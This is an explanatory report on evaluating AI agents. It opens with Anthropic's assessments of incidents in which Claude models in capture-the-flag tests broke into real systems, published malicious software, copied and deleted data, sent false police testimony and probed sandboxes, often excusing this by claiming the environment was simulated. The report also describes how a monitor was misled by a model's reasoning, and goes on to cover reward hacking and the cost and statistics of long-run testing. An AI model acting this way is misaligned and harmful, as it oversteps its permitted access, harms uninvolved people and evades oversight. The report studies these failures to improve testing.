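The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security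 After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

An artificial environment can bias results in either direction. In Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* study, which used fictional companies, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test. Results from such a test would be too favorable. But a model may also decide that harmful actions are acceptable because nothing around it is real, which would make the results too unfavorable. Knowing that a model suspects a test therefore doesn't tell an evaluator which way to correct the score.

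### Four tests with an open connection

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. One outside company built all the exercises. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity in released products. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

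| Model | How the run left the exercise | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It reached the internet early and made a plan that depended on it | It published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down partway through | It broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped |
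| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It failed to solve the exercise and found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | It copied user data and deleted records |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | It got into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information |

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a second misconfiguration prevented it from ending the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, some models cheated much less when they had an honest way to stop, and having one seems to matter here too. Anthropic reran the research model from the point where its target had disappeared, adding an instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty, and it quit within four turns every time. When the rerun began later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it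 quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three cases known at the time as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since the models had mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic judged the models more harshly, concluding that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that their conduct was reckless. It also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based only on the model's statements.

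Most of this evidence comes from the company that made the models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents but does not appear to have published its findings yet. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, is based only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it doesn't independently confirm what happened in these runs.

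### The same evidence with and without its context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system by showing each tool output from the run to a separate copy of the model without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted the output as a sign of a real system in only three of its actions, about 1%. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address the question in 27%.

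The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the separate copies had to answer a direct question while the model in the run could ignore it. But when the model took a position during the run, it almost always chose "simulated". The comparison is fairer for the research model, because Anthropic looked at a period when that model was testing whether the internet was real. Separate copies interpreted 66% of the evidence from that period as real. In the run, the model interpreted 31% as real and 38% as simulated, and was undecided or silent about the rest.

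A more serious objection is that the instructions had said there was no internet access, and someone who trusts that statement should need more evidence before concluding that a system is real. This could justify some of the gap, but it can't easily explain why Mythos 5 became less willing to admit possible harm as signs that the system was real accumulated.

Anthropic measured this by pausing the recorded run at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. The share was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the model published the malicious software around action 1,400. The model's long context was twice replaced with a shorter version. The share fell to almost nothing after the first replacement but jumped to about 40% after the second. These changes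 must have come mainly from what was in the model's context.

A single-step test would have missed this. An evaluator who showed Mythos 5 one output at a time would have correctly found that it can usually recognize signs of a real system, but would have been wrong to assume that it would still do so after hundreds of its own actions. In the earlier formula for the static score, an output shown alone and the same output at the end of a long run count as different histories.

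Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then had Mythos 5 continue from points near its harmful actions. The model never stopped without the reminder, but it stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context. That rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% after three turns.

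These tests used fixed histories, so they don't show how often Mythos 5 would ignore a reminder in a live run. The turns after the reminder apparently came from the original run, where the model had received no such reminder and so carried on. In a live run, 90% of the copies might have stopped at once, leaving few to reach the later turns.

### Stated beliefs and actions

Stronger signs that the internet was real did not make Mythos 5 less likely to act outside the exercise, which is evidence against the explanation that it acted harmfully because it thought the internet was fake. Anthropic changed the recorded tool outputs to make the environment look more real, then let the model continue for five turns. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, this raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It took actions outside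 the exercise in about 45% of continuations with or without the change. In one continuation, it wrote that the target "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was live on the public internet clearly changed the model's behavior. With that statement, the model never tried to publish the software by its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

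Mythos 5's stated probabilities were also unstable. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less when asked why it was proceeding despite that chance. Of the cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm, it withdrew the admission after this kind of question in 56% and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. An evaluator using a model's stated belief to correct a test score would have to decide which answer to use.

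Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When asked during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said it was authorized. Anthropic changed the model's transcript in several ways to test which belief mattered.

| What Anthropic added | Opus 4.7 continued to interact with the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record for a long-established business | 67% |
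| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

With the notice in place, most of the remaining interactions were read-only. A perfectly realistic environment would therefore not have been enough to make Opus 4.7 behave well, and evaluators should vary signs of authorization separately from signs of realism.

The research model stopped on its own after recognizing the name of a real company. In July, Anthropic cautiously noted that its newest model was the one that stopped. For the September assessment, Anthropic reran the model from just before that decision, for up to ten actions at a time, and it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. But Anthropic doesn't know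 whether the chances are independent, and a model that has decided to continue might never stop. Either way, a single run that ended well was weak evidence about the model.

### Audits that gave no warning

Anthropic audits its models before release with a program like Petri. These audits are closed-loop evaluations, yet they did not reveal misalignment this severe. According to Anthropic, none of them had included a cyber exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no intended solution within its scope. Much of the problem was that the tests did not cover the right situations, as was also true for the chatbot that manipulated gameable users.

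The length of the tests may also have mattered. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company, so a much shorter test of the same exercise would have shown no problem. Mythos 5, however, had settled on its plan by action 70. Anthropic is now adding tests with thousands of turns, with impossible tasks and with several agents.

A longer test also gives a grader more to read, and a model's reasoning can mislead the grader. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it had caused.

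Anthropic also had other models produce one turn from the critical points of the recorded runs. The table shows roughly how often each model did not go ahead with the harmful course.

| Source of the recording | Model that made the recording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

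Opus 5 looks like one of the safest models with the first recording and one of the least safe with the second, so an evaluator with only one recording could have drawn either conclusion, depending on which it was. Anthropic warns that these results may not be a reliable guide to the newer models, because those models wrote only one turn and their context contained another model's actions. It argues that a proper assessment has to put each model in a similar environment and let it act from the beginning.

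### A simulated repeat of the incidents

Anthropic therefore built new multi-turn scenarios with its auditing program. In the first, the model got a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by going out of scope, on a realistic but simulated internet. A run counted as severely harmful if the model took an action such as breaking into an outsider's system, planting malicious software or deceiving a person. In the second, the model got an ordinary coding task that it couldn't complete without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in.

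| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out so clearly in the first column, which covers 150 runs, that Anthropic's scenario design is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The other comparisons are less certain. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding tasks, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, did better in the capture-the-flag task than both of the newest models.

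In a third scenario, Anthropic recreated a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. None of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated platform. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports a connection between reward hacking in training and later attacks, but it isn't evidence of in-context reward hacking, because the training had changed the model's weights.

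Anthropic doubts that the capture-the-flag percentages carry over to real use. Its auditor tries to bring out bad behavior, and nobody knows how often real users combine an impossible task with unclear permission. A deeper problem is that models are right when they call the environment fake. In every run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it treated the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of those runs it seemed to regard the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people and organizations as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only after expressing the belief that they were in a simulation.

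The models may have concluded that they were in a simulation because of real clues, such as messages from supposed humans that sounded like a language model. In that case, their conclusion was justified, and they might behave better in a real system. Alternatively, an impossible task may have pushed them to use the belief as a convenient excuse, which they could also do in a real system, as Mythos 5 did.

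A forecast of how often a model will act harmfully in real use depends on how often it mistakes real systems for fake ones. Suppose a model decides that a test is fake in 60% of runs and acts harmfully in half of those runs only, for a 30% rate of harmful action in the test. If it decides that just 2% of comparable real tasks are fake, and again acts harmfully in half of those, the real rate is 1%. If it calls real systems fake just as readily when it is stuck, the real rate is 30%. A simulated test can measure how often the model calls a simulation fake, but not the rate for real tasks.

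Training may encourage the mistake. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior by saying, correctly, that the website or program was simulated. That assumption might be statistically sensible and still be a terrible reason to attack something, because real people bear the harm in the rare cases when it is wrong.

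### Testing without the live web

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described further cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Among other things, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic said these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. Loupia (2026) reports in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police false testimony about an unsolved murder during one test, and that no one noticed for two months. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations.

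The suspension protects outsiders, but it also removes situations that nobody designed. On a real website, a model can accidentally run into an expired login, a fee for one document or a form with legal consequences. On a simulated web, it meets only obstacles that someone built or another language model invented. Anthropic can now recreate the restrictions that Claude worked around in these cases, but it will have more trouble discovering new kinds of restriction.

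Disconnecting tests from the live web may also make them easier for models to recognize as tests. Even when the research model was connected to the real internet, it took a missing public file and some unusually fast replies as signs of a simulation. A saved or generated copy of the web will have many more missing files, and its forms won't work unless someone writes the responses. If models behave differently when they notice such flaws, disconnecting the tests makes them safer to run but makes their results harder to interpret.

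An evaluator could allow the agent to read real pages but not change anything, as OpenAI does with some online services in its simulated coding sessions. This would prevent false police tips and malicious uploads, but the agent could still copy private user data or get around a fee, since both require only reading. Limiting access to sites whose owners have agreed to take part would be safer, though those sites would represent only a small part of the web.

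Another option is to keep the environment realistic and stop the model just before it does harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An evaluator can still record the round in which the model first tried to cross the boundary, but not what it would have done after being blocked. In Anthropic's limited experiments with a different safeguard, which blocked individual actions and let the run continue, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped its attack. A test that ended at the first attempt would miss this difference.

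## What closed-loop tests cost and how much their numbers can show

After its models reached real systems, Anthropic began adding tests with thousands of turns. The cost of such tests grows faster than the number of turns, because the model reprocesses its whole history before each reply. A fixed budget therefore covers only a few runs, which provide little evidence about rare behavior.

### The price of a growing history

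Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens to the context. The model reads 2,000 tokens in round 1, 4,000 in round 2 and 100,000 in round 50. Over n rounds, the total is

2,000 · n(n + 1) / 2

If each round adds 2,000 tokens and the model processes the full history every time, a 50-round run uses 2.55 million input tokens, compared with 100,000 for 50 separate prompts of 2,000 tokens. A 100-round run uses 10.1 million, about four times as many as a 50-round run.

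Prompt caching lowers the price. If a new prompt begins with the same tokens as a recent one, the provider reuses its stored computation and charges less for that part. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. In an ideal run of 50 rounds, the provider writes 100,000 tokens to the cache and reads the other 2.45 million from it. The table shows the input costs for three models.

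| Model | 50 single prompts | 50-round run without caching | 50-round run with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $0.30 | $7.65 | $1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.40 | $10.20 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.80 | $20.40 | $1.49 |

The long run costs 25.5 times as much as the single prompts without caching, and 1.9 to 3.7 times as much with it. Even with caching, the cost grows faster than the number of rounds. At 500 rounds, Opus 5.5 would cost about $55, 14 times as much as 500 single prompts. The model's replies cost extra in both designs. If a language model plays the user, it also has to read the growing conversation.

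These savings depend on the cache staying valid. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, an entry lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it. If a set of program tests takes ten minutes, the evaluator pays to write the whole history again, or pays more in advance for a one-hour cache. Software that puts the current time at the start of every prompt prevents any cache match, and the 50-round run on Opus 5.5 would then cost $12.75, more than without caching.

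Anthropic also charges half price for requests that don't need an immediate reply. This discount suits single prompts, which an evaluator can submit all at once. In a closed loop, each prompt depends on the previous reply, so even an evaluator who batched each round across many runs would have to wait for 50 batches in a row.

In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% from caching for research agents running on four models. Their prompts began with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions, which were already in the cache when the measurements started. Caching only those instructions saved about as much as caching everything, so the study is weak evidence of how much caching a long history saves.

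### What evaluators have paid

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or just under $2 per run. Evaluating a model cost $13 on average on the cheapest of their nine benchmarks and over $450 on the most expensive, in which agents navigate websites. They didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on the website benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. The software around the model also affected the cost. On the same benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and another $171, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

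*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $3.26 per task on the leaderboard's 50 software bugs, with a range from $0.08 to $32. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a cost of more than $2,200 to run one model through a different benchmark once. Such figures call for caution because *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found inconsistent cost accounting in the leaderboard's records.

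Both money and capacity constrain testing. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may delay measurements of new models or lead it to skip some releases.

### Counting runs instead of rounds

Suppose an agent completes 20 runs of 50 rounds each without a reward hack. If p is the true share of runs with a hack, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 14%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on p.

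Counting the 1,000 clean rounds instead gives a valid bound of 0.3% per round only if the rounds are independent. If one run in ten had cheating in every round and the others had none, 10% of all rounds would contain cheating, yet a sample of 20 runs would have a 12% chance of containing none. Assuming independence also doesn't help with the original question, because a constant rate of 0.3% per round gives a 14% chance of cheating at least once in 50 rounds.

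The next table gives the bound for tests of different sizes in which no hack occurs, with input costs for Opus 5.5 at the prices above.

| Test with no hacks | 95% upper bound | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs of 50 rounds | 14% of runs | $20 |
| 80 runs of 50 rounds | 3.7% of runs | $79 |
| 299 runs of 50 rounds | 1% of runs | $296 |
| 2,995 runs of 50 rounds | 0.1% of runs | $2,965 |
| 10,000 independent single prompts | 0.03% of first replies | $80 |

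For about $80, an evaluator can get a bound of 0.03% from single-turn tests or 3.7% from closed-loop tests. The two bounds measure different things, because the single-turn bound doesn't cover later rounds, where new failures can appear. GPT-4o-mini, for example, falsely reported a complete checklist only in runs with reflection.

Runs can also depend on each other. If 1,000 clean runs all come from the same 20 tasks, they are good evidence about those tasks. But they provide only 20 observations for estimating the share of all such tasks on which the agent would cheat, so the bound is 14% again.

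### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software bugs. With nothing changed between runs, an agent's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Always picking the most probable token didn't remove the variation, because details of the computation, such as rounding, still differ between runs.

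Small differences grow through the feedback loop. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were identical. After that, one copy of the model searched for a particular piece of code and the other looked through the source code more generally, so their first commands returned different results. The first copy put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, an evaluator needs about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent to reliably detect a difference of two percentage points, and 36 to detect a difference of one. Thirty-six runs of 500 tasks are 18,000 attempts per agent, which would cost about $59,000 at the leaderboard's median price per bug.

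A stable average can hide unstable results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) tested one coding agent five times. The agent's overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), three runs of one office task from an identical starting state scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1. Running many scenarios once each is usually the better way to estimate an average rate, but an evaluator has to repeat scenarios to find out which ones cause trouble.

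When two models attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them task by task, which removes the effect of differences in task difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) covers the statistics of such paired comparisons. For agents, pairing still leaves a good deal of noise, because the same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in another.

All these studies measured competence. Misbehavior may vary more or less between runs, so evaluators should measure that variation instead of borrowing these figures.

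### Grading a long transcript

Suppose the hotel's tests compare invoice totals, and the agent is allowed to adjust how closely the totals must match. It first permits a difference of one cent for rounding. A few rounds later it permits ten cents, then one euro, then ten euros. Each change has a plausible reason and goes only slightly further than the last. A grader that reads one round at a time may therefore miss that the tests no longer check much, which it would see by comparing the first and last versions.

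Grading each round separately also produces more false alarms. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless rounds, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one round in 22% of harmless 50-round runs. A grader that reads the whole transcript makes one decision per run, but it has to find the relevant details among 100,000 tokens.

Grader errors matter most when misbehavior is rare. Suppose 1% of runs contain a hack, and the grader catches 80% of those but also flags 2% of clean runs. It will flag 2.8% of all runs, and fewer than a third of the flags will be correct. An evaluator who knows both error rates can calculate the true rate of 1%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 3% and the evaluator assumes 2%, the corrected estimate will be 2.3%.

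Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search agents' transcripts for problems that accuracy scores don't show. They found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also discovered that a program supplied with τ-bench contained examples from the test itself, and had to discard the runs they had already paid for. On three benchmarks, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, so a failure wasn't always the agent's fault.

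The researchers checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. This can show how often a flag is correct, but not how many cases the search missed. Estimating the number missed requires reading unflagged transcripts as well, and if only one in 500 of those contains a problem, finding even a few will mean reading thousands.

A consistent grader can still be wrong. In *AgentLens*, most of the variation between repeats came from whether the agent completed its tasks, not from the judge's scores. But a judge that accepts the same bad excuse every time adds no variation. The monitor that accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated made a similar mistake.

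### Tasks that only experts can grade

Grading gets harder as models take on longer and more open-ended work. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's updated measurements include tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Timing people on such long tasks is expensive.

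The update also includes tasks that require judgment. In one, Newsroom America reports, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. No program can grade such work, so 299 runs would need 299 expert reviews.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including uncertainty about how long the tasks take people widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. He also found that a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Likewise, a grader that misses half of every model's hacks may still rank the models correctly.

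### Repeating a test months later

A test may change even if the evaluator changes nothing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. Companies that resell access to a model may serve compressed versions under the same name. OpenAI also removed a setting from its interface, which broke several of the agents.

A closed-loop test has more parts that can change than a static one. The simulated user, the grader and the tools may each depend on outside services, and a change in the user's replies alters everything the tested model sees afterwards. In τ-bench, switching the simulated customer from one version of Claude Sonnet to another changed the agent's score.

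Saving the transcripts solves part of the problem, because later researchers can apply a new grader to old runs. Kapoor and colleagues have published all of their transcripts for reuse. But a transcript can't show how the old model would have responded to a new simulated user.

Whenever part of a test changes, an evaluator can rerun a reference model, preferably one whose weights are stored locally, to estimate how much the change affects the results. Suppose the reference model hacked in 10% of runs last year and hacks in 14% on this year's test, while a new model hacks in 15%. Most of the increase from 10% to 15% then probably comes from the change in the test. This comparison assumes that the change affects both models equally, which is doubtful if, for example, the new simulated user is more persuasive and only one of the models gives in to persuasion.

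### Ways to economise

The approach that takes the least compute is to screen many tasks with a single turn and use long runs only where the first reply looks suspicious. This assumes that later misbehavior leaves some trace in the first reply. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rarely hacked before its first failure, so a screen for hacks would have discarded most of the relevant tasks. A better screen would select tasks where the first program fails, because only those lead to feedback. With either screen, some long runs should go to randomly chosen tasks that it did not select, to check what it misses.

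*EarlyEval* predicts an agent's outcome before the run ends, which substantially reduced the number of steps on three benchmarks while largely preserving success rates and rankings. But because it predicts from the early part of a run, it could miss a behavior that appears suddenly in round 40.

Ndzomga's method runs only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that almost every agent solves or fails reveal little about which agents are better. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, and rankings stay mostly accurate after such cuts. Even for agents built on unfamiliar software, the best selection method put 90% of pairs in the right order, although predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable. The same rule would be risky in tests for misbehavior, because it would drop every task on which no earlier model had misbehaved, and a new kind of hack might first appear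 on one of those tasks.

An evaluator can also save a run's complete state and restart from there many times. Suppose the evaluator takes ten runs to round 30, then continues each one ten times to round 50. This produces 100 endings and uses 171 million input tokens before caching, compared with 255 million for 100 full runs. The saving is only a third because later rounds use more input tokens.

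The 100 endings also provide less information than 100 independent runs would. If the first 30 rounds determine whether the agent will cheat, the evaluator has only ten observations, and ten runs without cheating leave an upper bound of 26% on the cheating rate. Restarts miss any route to failure that none of the ten original runs took. They work best for studying a known critical moment, as when Anthropic reran its research model from just before the model stopped its attack. Restarts also need an environment that can return to its earlier state, which a live website can't do.

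Finally, an evaluator can test risky cases more often and correct the overall rate afterwards. Suppose 5% of real tasks are risky because their tests are incomplete, and the evaluator divides 400 long runs equally between risky and ordinary tasks. The agent hacks in 30 of the 200 risky runs and in none of the others. The raw rate is 7.5%, but the corrected rate is 5% × 15% = 0.75%.

The correction requires knowing how common risky tasks are in real use. It also leaves a lot of uncertainty, because the 200 clean runs on ordinary tasks are compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%. That rate would add 1.4 percentage points to the estimate, which is almost twice the estimate's current size. A loop effect that turns an ordinary task into a dangerous one could easily go unnoticed in those runs.

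To catch such effects, the evaluator can decide during a run whether it is risky. For instance, the software could make five copies of any run in which the agent has started to inspect the test files by round 20, and count each copy as a fifth of a run. With these weights, the estimated rate is correct on average even if inspecting the files is unrelated to hacking. In that case, though, the evaluator has used compute on extra copies of the wrong runs and learned little more about the hacks.
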